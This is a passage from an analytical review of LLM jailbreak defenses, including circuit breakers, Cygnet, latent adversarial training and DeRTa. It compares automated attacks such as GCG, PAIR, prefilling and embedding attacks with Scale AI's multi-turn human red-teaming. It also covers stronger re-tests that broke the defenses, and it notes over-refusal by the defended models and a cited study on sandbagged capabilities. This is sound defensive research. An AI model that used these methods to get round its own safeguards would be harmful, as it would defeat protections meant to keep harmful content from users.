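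Among the text-only attacks, PAIR succeeded most often against the rerouted versions of both models, at 7.5 percent on Llama-3 and 23.3 percent on Mistral. GCG was far stronger than PAIR against the undefended Llama-3 but weaker after rerouting. Because PAIR adapts its wording to the model's replies, it is the attack in the table most like a person trying to persuade the model. The numbers are small (7.5 percent is about 18 requests), but the same pattern on two models suggests that rerouting protects less well against rewording than against strings of odd tokens.

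### Cygnet's zeros

Cygnet has a zero in nine of the ten rows. Only the embedding attack broke it, on 7.9 percent of requests. Zou and colleagues describe this as a reduction of roughly two orders of magnitude, but the averages give a somewhat smaller reduction of about 48-fold.

An attack with a true success rate above zero can also produce zero successes in a test. If about 240 requests were a random sample of all harmful requests, and the attack's true success rate were 1.2 percent, the test would still find no successes about one time in twenty. This correction is minor, since 1.2 percent would also be an excellent result, but it applies only to the same attack run in the same way, not to different attacks.

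What Cygnet shows about circuit breakers is also hard to tell. The paper describes the rerouting recipe in detail, including the layers and the number of training steps, but describes Cygnet only as a combination of rerouting with other representation-control methods. Cygnet scored better than the original Llama-3 on most capability tests, which rerouting alone did not achieve, so other parts of its training must have contributed. The results for Llama-3 with RR are less impressive but much easier to interpret.

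### How hard the attacks pushed

The attacks varied in how much effort went into each request. For prefilling, Zou and colleagues used one generic form of opening, which restated the request as though the model had agreed to it. They say an opening written for the particular request can be more effective. The 3.3 percent for Llama-3 with RR therefore comes from a fairly mild version of the attack.

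The embedding attack optimized 20 token positions for at most 500 steps, always from the same starting point. It stopped early once the desired opening was likely enough, because further optimization sometimes made the answers less coherent. The RepE attack used different strengths for Llama-3 and Mistral. Zou and colleagues mention no separate setting for the defended versions, so they may not have retuned the attack after rerouting changed the model.

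GCG and the embedding attack also use an objective better suited to attacking refusal training than circuit breakers. Both raise the probability that the model starts its answer with a particular agreeable sentence. This is usually enough against an ordinary model, which tends to continue with the harmful answer once it has agreed. A model with circuit breakers may well produce the agreeable sentence and then output nonsense. The attack has then failed even though the search met its objective, and more steps toward that objective won't necessarily help. An attacker who knew about the defense would choose an objective that took the rest of the answer into account.

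None of the ten settings used an attack designed around the specific defense, which would be an adaptive attack in the strong sense. GCG and the embedding attack had white-box access, so the test does cover attackers who can see everything inside the model.

### What rerouting costs

A defense that made the model useless would also score well against jailbreaks, so Zou and colleagues measured capability with MT-Bench and the OpenLLM average. MT-Bench scores a model's conversational answers out of 10, and the OpenLLM average combines six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

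| Model | MT-Bench | OpenLLM average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 8.05 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3 with RR | 8.00 | 68.3 |
| Cygnet | 8.21 | 71.9 |
| Mistral | 7.60 | 65.4 |
| R2D2 | 6.00 | 61.2 |
| Mistral with RR | 7.53 | 65.4 |

Rerouting changed the average scores by less than 1 percent. Some individual scores changed more. On HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, Llama-3 lost 1.8 points and Mistral lost 2.2, but slight gains on other tests offset most of these losses.

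The comparison with R2D2 somewhat overstates rerouting's advantage. R2D2 had only supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and was probably worse at conversation than Mistral-7B-Instruct even before adversarial training. R2D2's MT-Bench score is 21 percent lower than Mistral's, but Zou and colleagues attribute a loss of just over 8 percent to adversarial training, presumably measured from R2D2's own starting point. Even that loss is much larger than the loss from rerouting.

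Capability tests can miss over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests or breaking off the answers to them, so the researchers tested for it with 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They searched the answers for refusal phrases. For models with circuit breakers, they also measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable, to catch answers that had turned into gibberish.

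Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent, or from 11 requests to 31. Mistral's rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent. R2D2 refused 10.6 percent of requests, and Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6 percent. Zou and colleagues use these figures to argue that the increase is acceptable.

That seems fair, but nearly three times as many refusals is a real drawback, and a larger one than the capability scores would suggest. The increase was also measured on everyday requests, which probably include few harmless questions about poisons, weapons or hacking, where a circuit breaker is more likely to misfire. XSTest collects such questions, but the researchers couldn't have used it as a fair test because they had trained on it. They also give no WildChat figure for Cygnet, where it would be most useful, because a model that never gives a harmful answer under nine kinds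 of attack may also be refusing many harmless requests.

### New attacks on familiar harms

HarmBench measures protection against unfamiliar attacks much better than protection against unfamiliar harms. The defended models in the main table were trained on a wide range of harm categories, and HarmBench's requests fall into much the same categories. This overlap matters because when Zou and colleagues trained models on a single category, the models were most robust to harms close to their training data.

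The team kept HarmBench's standard behaviors out of the training data by filtering with BLEU, a score that counts shared words and short phrases. A differently worded request for the same thing could pass through this filter, and the team mentions no such filter for the contextual behaviors. It's reasonable for a developer to train on the harms that matter most, but someone who wanted a kind of harmful text that the training set had missed might find the model less robust than the 3.8 percent figure suggests. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of category, so the size of this effect seems to depend on the model.

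### Images and agents

Zou and colleagues also applied rerouting to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which accepts images, and tested it on 133 harmful requests that each came with a picture. The attack used gradients to alter the picture over 1,000 steps and could change each color value by up to 32 on a scale of 255. Under attack, the original model complied with 91.0 percent of the requests and the rerouted one with 14.3 percent. They also tried a prompt that told the original model to refuse harmful questions. The prompt reduced compliance from 77.4 to 12.0 percent when there was no attack, but compliance under attack was 96.2 percent.

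To test AI agents, which are models that act by calling software functions, the developers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions such as sending fraudulent emails. Rerouting reduced Llama-3's compliance from 58 to 8 percent. When the test forced the model to begin with a function call, much as in prefilling, it complied with 14 percent of requests with rerouting. Without it, compliance was 87 percent in one version of the results and 82 percent in another. The developers' stated reduction of 84 percent matches the first version. The model's score on a standard test of function calling rose slightly with rerouting, from 74.8 to 76.0.

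### The tests of latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training with six attacks: the undisguised request, PAIR, prefilling, AutoPrompt, GCG, and GCG combined with a many-shot attack, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. They used StrongREJECT, a grader that runs on GPT-4o, to determine which answers counted as jailbreaks. They averaged the results over three random training seeds, which makes a lucky training run a less likely explanation for them.

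LAT lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 48.8 to 6.8 percent, and that of GCG attacks from 19.7 to 0.9 percent. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. This drop was larger than the 0.6 points the same model lost with rerouting, though neither loss is large.

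The developers combined LAT with refusal training and perturbations of the input embeddings. An early version of the paper helps to separate their effects by reporting results for one Llama-3 model per method. With refusal training alone, prefilling's success rate halved to 24.5 percent, but GCG's rose from 19.7 to 27.0 percent. With both kinds of perturbation added, prefilling succeeded 5.1 percent of the time and GCG 1.4 percent. Refusal training therefore can't explain the result against GCG.

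The benefit of adding deeper perturbations to those at the input is less clear. For Llama 2 7B, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained models with embedding perturbations alone. AutoPrompt succeeded 11.1 percent of the time after plain refusal training, 0.7 percent after training with embedding perturbations, and 0.6 percent after training with both those and LAT. LAT therefore had almost no room to improve on the embedding perturbations against that attack, but the full method had the best average over all the attacks.

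It also matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure for Llama 2, using far less computation. The difference in computation matters because few developers would pay to train a large model with R2D2.

The two papers' results can't show whether rerouting or LAT is the better defense. Both teams attacked the same undefended model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with prefilling and GCG, but they used different judges and attack settings. Zou and colleagues got success rates of 84.9 percent with prefilling and 44.5 percent with GCG, while Sheshadri and colleagues got 48.8 and 19.7 percent. The gap between these measurements of the same model is much larger than the differences between the defended models.

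### The wording of the claims

An early version of the circuit-breaker paper, which still called the method short-circuiting, describes the method as "highly robust against adversarial attacks" and a promising path forward in the adversarial arms race. It also calls the work the "first convincing demonstration" that a technique can significantly improve the trade-off between capability and harmlessness. The second claim is narrower than it sounds, and the results support it rather well. Among the models tested, the rerouted ones became much more robust and lost almost no capability.

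The first claim is the one that went beyond its evidence. In the summary on Gray Swan's website, Zou and colleagues say the methods protect models from "strong, unseen adversarial attacks without compromising model capability". The summary doesn't mention how many messages the attacker may send. The conclusion in the paper's current version claims a dramatic improvement only for "single-turn conversations", and only against attempts to extract content that the model should never produce. Someone who read only the summary could easily have thought the result covered ordinary chatbot use, where an attacker can keep sending messages.

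Even for single messages, the average success rate isn't the risk a developer faces. An attacker can try several methods on the same request and needs only one of them to work. For any set of attacks, the share of requests that at least one of them breaks must satisfy

max ASR(*g*) ≤ ASR(any) ≤ Σ ASR(*g*)

where *g* runs over the attacks. It equals the lower limit if the other attacks break only requests that the best one also breaks, and the upper limit if no two attacks break the same request. On the rerouted Llama-3, PAIR succeeded on 7.5 percent of the requests, GCG on 2.5 and TAP-Transfer on 2.1. An attacker with all three would therefore have broken between 7.5 and 12.1 percent, roughly two to three times the reported average of 3.8. Any further attack, or a longer run of the same ones, can raise this figure and can't lower it.

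Tests of this kind give a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. They can show that a defense fails, or that it beats another defense under the same attacks at the same budgets. Both teams showed the latter. The tests can't establish the most that a better attacker would achieve. If nine varied attacks have been tried on an image classifier with a fixed limit on pixel changes, it might be reasonable to bet that a much better attacker is unlikely, but for text that depends on whether the tested attacks resemble what people actually do.

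In an early version of their paper, Sheshadri and colleagues claim "state-of-the-art defense performance" against jailbreaks, among other problems. In the later version, they acknowledge that they could still jailbreak their model with handwritten prompts, and give as an example a request framed as an innocent question about history. They put the model online so that others could try to jailbreak it, noting that they had built it to beat baselines with a single technique, not as a product with the best available protection.

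## The 2024 test by human red-teamers

Scale AI supplies AI developers with training data and testing. In the summer of 2024, Li and colleagues at the company asked its professional red-teamers to attack four defended models by chatting with them. The researchers argued that tests with single messages are a poor guide to how well a defense will prevent misuse, because people normally send a chatbot many messages.

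### Half an hour in a chat window

All four models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One was trained with representation rerouting (RR), one with latent adversarial training (LAT), and one with DeRTa (Decoupled Refusal Training), which trains a model to break off and refuse partway through a harmful answer as well as at the start. The fourth was Cygnet. Li and colleagues left out defenses trained against one specific attack, such as R2D2, and added no filters around the models. They ran three models from public weights and accessed Cygnet through Gray Swan's API, with the company's permission, between 27 July and 7 August.

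The harmful requests were the same 240 HarmBench behaviors that Zou and colleagues had used. The red-teamers had roughly the access of someone using ChatGPT in a browser. They couldn't see the weights or token probabilities, edit the model's earlier replies, or write the opening of an answer for it. They could send as many messages as they liked and set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, to 0, 0.5 or 1.

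A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for each request and then rated the attempt a failure, a partial success or a full success. If the model had answered only some parts of the request, the attempt was a partial success, and another red-teamer started from scratch without seeing it. A reviewer checked every claimed full success against HarmBench's criteria. If the reviewer rejected the claim, one more red-teamer tried from scratch, and a different reviewer checked the new result. An attempt approved by a reviewer counted as a jailbreak only if GPT-4o also classified it as successful under the same criteria.

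Up to three people could therefore work on one request. But the procedure doesn't seem to have allowed a second attempt after an outright failure, so probably only one person tried many of the unbroken requests, for half an hour each.

Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before their release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and a few had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. At least six worked on each defense, though the group changed over time.

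For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks against the RR, LAT and DeRTa models with HarmBench's default settings: GCG, AutoPrompt, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and Zero-Shot. Zero-Shot uses another language model to write an attack without feedback from the target. All six attacks deliver their final prompt in a single message. Crescendo, an automated attack that works over several turns, would have matched the human test more closely, but its developers hadn't yet released their code.

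### The success rates

These are the attack success rates in percent:

| Attack | RR | LAT | DeRTa | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Any of the automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 (developers' figure) |
| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 0.0 (developers' figure) |
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 0.0 (developers' figure) |
| Zero-Shot | 1.7 | 3.8 | 16.2 | – |
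| AutoPrompt | 1.2 | 0.0 | 23.8 | – |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.8 | 0.0 | 34.2 | – |
| AutoDAN | 0.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 0.0 (developers' figure) |

People broke RR on 124 of the 240 requests, whereas the six automated attacks together broke it on 20. The gap between the human and combined automated success rates was widest for LAT, at 65.4 percentage points, and narrowest for DeRTa, at 19.6. The combined automated rate is an upper bound only for these six attacks at these settings, although Li and colleagues call it an upper bound on automated success.

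According to the abstract, human jailbreaks succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against defenses with reported single-digit success rates under automated attack. The 70 percent figure doesn't hold for RR, which people broke 51.7 percent of the time. The single-digit figure doesn't fit DeRTa very well, because each of the six automated attacks broke it on at least 16 percent of the requests in this study. Only the LAT and Cygnet results match both figures.

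The automated results are also an independent check on the developers' tests. Against the rerouted Llama-3, PAIR succeeded 5.4 percent of the time and GCG 2.9 percent, compared with the 7.5 and 2.5 percent that Zou and colleagues had reported. Against LAT, the rates were 5.8 and 2.9 percent, compared with 3.3 and 0.9 percent in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, who used a different judge. The developers had therefore described their models' resistance to these attacks fairly accurately, and the human red-teamers succeeded against models that did resist automated attacks.

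Cygnet shows the largest gap, from zero under automated attacks to 70.4 percent under human attack, but this comparison is also the least controlled. Li and colleagues ran no automated attacks on Cygnet and copied the zeros from its developers' paper. The developers may have used a different system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers directly. The zero for combined attacks also covers only three of the six attacks. It omits the 7.9 percent that Zou and colleagues reported for the embedding attack, because that attack edits what happens inside the model.

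The success rate of human attacks on Cygnet also depends on whether to count jailbreaks that came after its circuit breaker fired. The breaker flags harmful content. When it fired on Gray Swan's public chat page, the conversation ended, but the API let the conversation continue. The headline figure counts only the 169 requests on which people jailbroke Cygnet before the breaker fired. They succeeded on another 17 by continuing afterwards, which brings the total to 186 requests, or 77.5 percent. Ending the conversation therefore gave some protection, but the great majority of successful jailbreaks came before the breaker fired.

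A successful jailbreak took 12.6 minutes on average for DeRTa, 13.9 for RR, 16.5 for Cygnet and 17.3 for LAT. These averages show how little effort a typical success needed, but they can't be used to rank the defenses because they exclude failures and no attempt could last longer than 30 minutes. If a defense stops all the difficult requests, its average includes only the quick successes. This could explain why people broke RR the least often but nearly the fastest.

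Automated scores also poorly predicted which requests a person could get answered. Li and colleagues report that some subjects, such as harassment and bullying, were harder for the automated attacks than for people. The test set contains only 21 harassment and bullying requests, so this is weak evidence. But a developer who used automated results to decide which subjects need more protection could choose the wrong ones.

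### How much chance could explain

With 240 requests, luck could have moved each rate by several points. An approximate 95 percent interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* requests is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For RR, *p* is 124/240, or 0.517, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.517 × 0.483/240) ≈ 0.063. The human success rate therefore has an interval of roughly 45 to 58 percent. For the combined automated attacks, which broke 20 requests, the interval is about 5 to 12 percent. Li and colleagues use exact intervals, which are slightly wider, but sampling error still can't explain a gap of 43 points.

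These intervals treat the requests as a random sample but the attackers as fixed, so they don't cover how the results might change with a different group of people. With as few as six red-teamers on a defense, a couple of unusually good or bad ones could shift the rate noticeably. Li and colleagues trained everyone the same way but acknowledge that skill and experience may vary. A second team might get 40 or 65 percent on RR, but only a very unskilled team would get as little as 8 percent.

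### Why the order of RR and Cygnet reversed

In the developers' tests, automated attacks succeeded less often against Cygnet than against the rerouted Llama-3, at an average of 0.8 percent versus 3.8 percent. But human attackers broke Cygnet on 45 more requests than they did the rerouted Llama-3. This difference of nearly 19 percentage points is also too large to be sampling error, which would allow for about 9 points either way.

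Li and colleagues take the reversal as a warning that automated success rates may not predict human ones. That warning is right, but the study can't show that Cygnet is the weaker defense, because the red-teamers and their experience changed between defenses. The red-teamers' comments in an optional survey suggest that they worked on RR early, then on DeRTa, Cygnet and LAT. One joined only at the very end of the work on RR. Others compare Cygnet with tactics they had used on DeRTa, and one mentions finding a method for LAT that they hadn't thought of when they worked on Cygnet. Practice may therefore explain some of the difference between RR and Cygnet.

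The survey suggests another explanation. Once RR had produced gibberish, the rest of the conversation was usually useless and the red-teamer had to go back or start over, whereas Cygnet could still reply coherently after it had refused. That would give an attacker more chances against Cygnet within the same half hour, so RR's crude behavior may have been an advantage.

### The test of an unlearned model

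Li and colleagues also tested RMU, the unlearning method from which RR took part of its design. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct themselves, after trying a range of settings, and confirmed that the model scored lower on questions about hazardous knowledge while keeping most of its general ability. The test used 43 biosecurity questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, rewritten to require answers in the model's own words. The red-teamers had no technical background in the subject and couldn't get far in 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit, let them choose their questions, and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. Human graders assessed all the answers. The red-teamers recovered the knowledge for 51.2 percent of the questions, compared with 25.6 percent for the six automated attacks together and 11.6 percent for the best single attack.

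This evidence is weaker than the HarmBench results. The human red-teamers succeeded on 22 of 43 questions (interval roughly 35 to 67 percent), and the automated attacks combined succeeded on 11 (about 14 to 41 percent). The intervals overlap, but a gap this large would still be fairly unlikely by chance. A successful attempt took 20.5 minutes on average, so the 22 successes account for less than 8 of the 240 hours. The rest went into failed attempts or work that the average doesn't include. Unlearning made the red-teamers' work much harder but didn't make the knowledge unrecoverable. Nathaniel Li led both this study and the paper that introduced RMU, so he was reporting a weakness in his own method.

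### What differed besides the attacker

The study compares human red-teamers with automated attacks, but the two also operated under different rules. Some of these differences raised the human success rate relative to the automated one, and others lowered it.

Li and colleagues emphasize the difference in the number of turns, which favored the humans. They report that 91.62 percent of successful HarmBench jailbreaks required more than one turn. "Took" would be safer than "required", because nobody asked the red-teamers to succeed in one message if they could. If the remaining 8.4 percent applies to all 685 successes on the four models, people succeeded with a single message about 57 times. That is 6 percent of the 960 combinations of request and model, close to what PAIR achieved on RR and LAT.

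The 6 percent is only a minimum for what these red-teamers could have done in a single turn, because people with unlimited messages have no reason to fit an attack into one. The number of turns therefore may not explain everything. Separating its effect from that of human skill would require testing people who may send only one message, or programs that may send many. Li and colleagues propose both experiments for later work.

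Retries also favored the humans. Within the half hour, they could send as many messages and start over as often as they liked, and they needed only one harmful answer. HarmBench judges one final answer per request for an automated attack. A program such as GCG queries the model far more often than a person can type, but it uses those queries to make an agreeable opening more likely, not to check full answers and stop at the first harmful one. Being able to choose the temperature helped the humans for a similar reason, since the same message can get a refusal at one setting and an answer at another. However, one red-teamer noticed no big differences between the settings, so temperature may not have mattered much.

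The humans could also adapt to each defense. The survey contains many remarks about what a particular model tended to catch or let through, and the red-teamers changed their approach accordingly. This was in effect an adaptive attack in the strong sense, though they couldn't see inside the models. The automated attacks used the same default settings on every defense, and for PAIR those defaults include the weaker open model that writes its prompts. A person who works through dozens of requests on one model also learns from the earlier ones, whereas GCG starts each request from scratch.

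GCG and AutoPrompt had the advantage in access because they used the models' weights and gradients, which the human red-teamers couldn't. Li and colleagues also forbade some techniques that a real attacker might use through an API, such as prefilling. One red-teamer's comment on DeRTa suggests that a particular technique became off-limits partway through the project, presumably because it worked too well.

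A person had 30 minutes for each request and GCG needs about 20, so the two took similar amounts of clock time. But the people cost far more, and Li and colleagues say that a comparison at equal cost might turn out differently. With the same budget, the automated attacks could have run far longer or tried many more variants. However, the time limit makes the human success rate an underestimate of the real risk, because a criminal usually wants a few particular answers, not 240 on every subject in HarmBench, and can spend days on them or bring in more people.

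### Two procedures for judging

Li and colleagues deliberately judged human attacks more strictly than automated ones. A human jailbreak went to GPT-4o only after both the red-teamer and a reviewer had judged it successful. GPT-4o then rejected 11.6 percent of the approved jailbreaks on RR and 11.3 percent of those on LAT. If all the approved jailbreaks had counted, the human attacks' success rate would have been about 58 percent on RR and about 85 percent on LAT.

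GPT-4o first graded the answers produced by the automated attacks. Human reviewers then read all 464 answers it had flagged as harmful and 100 randomly chosen answers it had passed. They found no missed jailbreaks among the 100, but they disagreed with many of the flags because GPT-4o had often flagged partial answers, harmful text unrelated to the request, or plain repetition of the background material. An answer was supposed to count as a jailbreak only if both GPT-4o and the human reviewer classified it as one.

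The published success rates for the six automated attacks may include answers that human reviewers rejected. The rates on RR, LAT and DeRTa convert to 30, 30 and 404 successful answers, which add up to 464, the number GPT-4o flagged before anyone reviewed the flags. The match may be a coincidence or an error in the description. If it is neither, the true rates are lower and the gap between human and automated attacks is larger than reported, so the main finding would still hold.

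Li and colleagues caution against comparing the human and automated rates directly, with good reason given the differences in turns, retries and adaptation, and they don't claim that people are the better attackers. Which advantage helped the red-teamers hardly matters to someone deciding whether to deploy one of these models, however, because an ordinary chat user can also send many messages, start over and learn from refusals. The red-teamers needed only the access such a user has, and they succeeded on more than half of the requests. A combined automated rate of 8 or 10 percent had given no indication that they would.

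### The missing baseline

Li and colleagues didn't have their red-teamers attack the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their study shows that people can often break the defended models, but without that comparison it can't show how much the defenses helped.

Suppose that the same people would have broken the undefended model on a share *b* of the requests. The proportion of successful jailbreaks that RR prevented is then

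1 − 0.517/*b*

If *b* is 1, meaning the red-teamers would have broken the undefended model every time, RR prevented 48 percent of their successes and was a useful obstacle. If *b* is 0.6, RR prevented only 14 percent and hindered them only slightly.

Since *b* can't exceed 1, the study does set an upper limit on the benefit. Against these attackers, with this much time, RR prevented at most 48 percent of the jailbreaks, Cygnet 30 percent, LAT 25 percent and DeRTa 12 percent. The developers had reported that RR cut the average success rate of their own attacks on Llama-3 by 90 percent. So even if *b* is 1, RR protected much less well against people than against those attacks.

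DeRTa is a doubtful substitute for an undefended baseline, although the same organization attacked it under the same rules and broke it 87.9 percent of the time. If the undefended Llama-3 were at least as easy to break as DeRTa, RR would have prevented at least 41 percent of the successes. But automated attacks suggest that the undefended model may be harder to break. AutoDAN succeeded on 29.6 percent of requests against DeRTa, while Zou and colleagues had found that it succeeded on only 3.7 percent against the undefended Llama-3. PAIR succeeded 29.6 percent of the time against DeRTa and 18.7 percent against the undefended model. The two teams' settings differed somewhat, but DeRTa's training may have made the model easier to jailbreak in some ways.

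The red-teamers' impressions are inconclusive. One who knew the normal Llama 3 thought LAT was only marginally harder to break and that the same tactics worked on both. Others found LAT and Cygnet definitely harder than most models they had worked with, but they were comparing them with various commercial models. Bullwinkel and colleagues later compared a circuit-breaker model with the original Llama, though they used an automated multi-turn attack instead of human red-teamers. The attack succeeded only slightly less often against the circuit-breaker model.

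Unfortunately, the baseline is missing. Testing one more model would have added only a quarter to the HarmBench work, and the test would then have measured how much the defenses help, as well as showing that they fail.

### What the red-teamers noticed

In the survey, Li and colleagues asked about each defense's strengths and weaknesses. The answers are anecdotes from an unstated number of people, but they describe things a success rate can't show.

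The most common complaint about RR was that it seemed to react to particular words. Several red-teamers said the model collapsed into gibberish when certain terms came up, even in harmless conversations. One wrote that this could happen with a general question about medicine once the answer mentioned illness. These reports are some evidence against the hope that rerouting would act on the harmful process behind an answer. If they are right, the model partly learned to break off whenever it came near certain subjects, which would block harmless uses of those subjects and do little against a harmful conversation that avoided the usual words.

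A few of these comments may describe RMU instead of RR. Some red-teamers link RR with virology, which was the subject of the unlearning test, and RMU also tends to produce gibberish, so they may have confused the two. The story about the medical question in particular could be about RMU.

LAT rarely produced nonsense, but it would cut off an answer partway through and then refuse to go on, sometimes even when the next question was harmless. One red-teamer similarly complained that Cygnet wouldn't discuss some simple, innocent topics. Another wrote "I wouldn't want to use any of them" about all the defended models, because they were too restrictive to be useful.

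Red-teamers work close to forbidden subjects, so they run into false alarms far more often than most users would. Their reports support the suspicion that the rerouted Llama-3 misfires more often on legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, but they don't contradict its low refusal rate on everyday requests. The models could annoy honest users and still give in to a persistent attacker, which would be awkward for the developers.

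### The published conversations

Li and colleagues released their successful jailbreaks as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), with 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. Each entry records how long the jailbreak took, the temperature, the main tactic and the red-teamer's comments. Researchers have to apply for access, and the license excludes commercial use. Li and colleagues argue that the release adds little risk because collections of handwritten jailbreaks already circulate widely.

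The researchers removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, partly to comply with American export controls. The reported rates imply about 707 successful attacks across the HarmBench and unlearning tests, so roughly a quarter of the successful attacks are probably missing from the dataset. The researchers also deleted all the models' answers. This was a sensible precaution, but outsiders can read only what the red-teamers wrote and have to trust the reviewers and GPT-4o on whether the answers were harmful.

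The dataset is also limited as a test for new models. The red-teamers wrote their later messages in response to what the original model had just said. A new model will answer the opening differently, so the recorded follow-up may make no sense. Replaying the conversations is easy and repeatable, but it loses much of the adaptation that made the original attacks work, so a model that resists the replay may still fail against the same red-teamers.

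### How the developers responded

Before publication, Li and colleagues sent their findings and data to the teams that developed the defenses. In the acknowledgements, they thank Andy Zou and Long Phan from the circuit-breaker team, Phillip Guo from the LAT team and Youliang Yuan from the DeRTa team, among others, for assistance and feedback. They presented the study in a short talk at a red-teaming workshop in December 2024, held at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

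Gray Swan doesn't appear to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is a sentence in the current version of the circuit-breaker paper that limits its claim to single-turn conversations, though the human test may not have prompted it. The limited claim is consistent with everything the red-teamers found.

The LAT developers, Sheshadri and colleagues, could have responded to the human test, since they published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* after it, in 2025. The abstract still presents targeted LAT as an effective tool for defending against harmful behaviors. The human test doesn't refute that, because the paper mainly claims to improve on other training methods, and people may well have found a model without LAT easier to break. The July 2025 revision doesn't cite the study by Li and colleagues. It describes the Llama-3 model trained with LAT as relatively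 difficult to jailbreak by hand, but doesn't mention that Scale's red-teamers had broken LAT on three quarters of HarmBench's requests, in about 17 minutes per success.

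## Re-tests with stronger automated attacks

Li and colleagues ran their automated attacks at default settings, so the low scores don't show whether stronger automated attacks could have exposed the weakness without human red-teamers. Two groups had begun to answer this question in July 2024, a month before the human results came out, by changing details of the developers' own tests.

### The embedding attack, run again

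Zou and colleagues had included the embedding attack to approximate the worst case. It succeeded on only 9.6 percent of requests against the rerouted Llama-3 and 15.7 percent against the rerouted Mistral.

Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler repeated the embedding attack on the published models with three changes, and it succeeded 100 percent of the time. They replaced the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into adjustments, because the original was very sensitive to step size. They also started the search from a different point and generated several answers per attack instead of one. They tuned none of the settings, so the result doesn't depend on an extensive search for values that happened to work.

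Generating several answers changes how success is counted as well as the attack itself, because each request gets more chances. The extra chances alone are unlikely to explain the jump, since even ten independent tries at 9.6 percent each would produce at least one success only about 64 percent of the time. The developers' low figure seems to have come largely from testing with an attack that searched badly, a mistake researchers had also made with image classifiers.

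A chat user couldn't run this attack, because the adjusted embeddings generally match no words anyone could type. Schwinn and Geisler concede that their findings may not carry over directly to the threats that language model developers worry about. Someone who has downloaded the weights could use the attack, but can usually get harmful answers more simply by fine-tuning the refusals away. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes an exception, a rerouted model whose password-protected ability stayed hidden even under fine-tuning, although removing the adapter undid the rerouting.

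The attack matters more as evidence about the theory that rerouting interrupts a harmful answer whatever input led to it. If some inputs still let the model write the whole answer, rerouting does not always block it, and it is still unclear whether ordinary text can also get the model to do this.

In July 2024, Confirm Labs, a research group that develops white-box attacks, published some early evidence that an automated attack can break a model trained with circuit breakers. Its post, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, describes a method guided by the model's internal activations. The method needs the model's weights to find an attack, but the attack itself is an ordinary prompt. The group reports that it broke the model easily, even when the prompt had to read as fluent text.

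### Changing what the attack aims for

In the circuit-breaker paper, GCG and the embedding attack try to make one particular agreeable opening likely. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* says this of all the paper's attacks, which is an overstatement because translating a request involves no such search. Confirm Labs asked whether the defense had become specialized to that kind of opening. The attack worked when the group changed the target, which Confirm Labs calls a moderate vulnerability.

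The evidence was thin, and a reader objected in the comments that the group had tried several targets on a single request and then reported success on that same request. The reader also thought that developers could easily train against other openings. One of the researchers replied that the working target was only the fourth they had tried, that the number of possible openings is very large, and that no model they had seen came close to resisting them all. Another commenter argued that even a single case is informative, since a defense has to hold in the worst case. That seems right, but one case can't show how often the attack would work.

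Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, supplied the missing measurement. They kept GCG's search but gave it an objective that adapts to the model's own answers and rewards harmful ones, instead of rewarding a fixed opening. They ran both versions on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors, with these success rates in percent:

| Model | Fixed opening | Adaptive objective |
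|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 35 | 73 |
| Llama-3 with RR | 2 | 23 |

The 2 percent rate is close to the 2.5 percent that Zou and colleagues found for GCG. Changing the objective raised the rate more than tenfold, to 23 percent. With 200 requests, the 95 percent interval for that figure is about 17 to 29 percent, so sampling error can't explain the rise.

The table also has the undefended baseline that the human test lacked. Rerouting cut the success rate from 35 to 2 percent against the fixed opening, a 94 percent reduction, and from 73 to 23 percent against the adaptive objective, a 68 percent reduction. Rerouting therefore still gave real protection against the adaptive objective, more than the 23 percent alone would suggest. But the standard attack, with its fixed opening, made the defense look stronger than it was, in relative as well as absolute terms.

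The paper's abstract gives a more dramatic comparison, from 2 to 50 percent, but the two figures have different denominators. The 50 percent covers only requests on which an earlier attack had broken the undefended Llama-3, and the search could use the harmful answers from those successes. This subset contains about 70 or about 146 of the 200 requests, depending on which earlier attack the paper means, so the successes amount to roughly 18 or 37 percent of the full set. Either figure is a minimum, because the researchers didn't try the method on the remaining requests. They also worked under a tight limit on computing time.

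Geisler and colleagues also tried a smaller change, keeping the standard objective and only choosing openings better suited to the model. The attack then reached 14 percent. This supports what Confirm Labs had suspected from testing a single request, though the adaptive objective strengthened the attack much more.

The study used HarmBench's judge both to guide the search and to score the final answers, which is a weakness because the search may find the judge's mistakes along with real jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues later saw something similar in a test of another defense, where an attacking program raised its score by repeating a string many times. Geisler and colleagues published randomly chosen answers and saw no systematic problem in them. They mention, however, that the rerouted model often began to stutter late in its answers, so the success rate may overstate how useful some of those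 answers would be to a criminal.

### More kinds of attack on latent adversarial training

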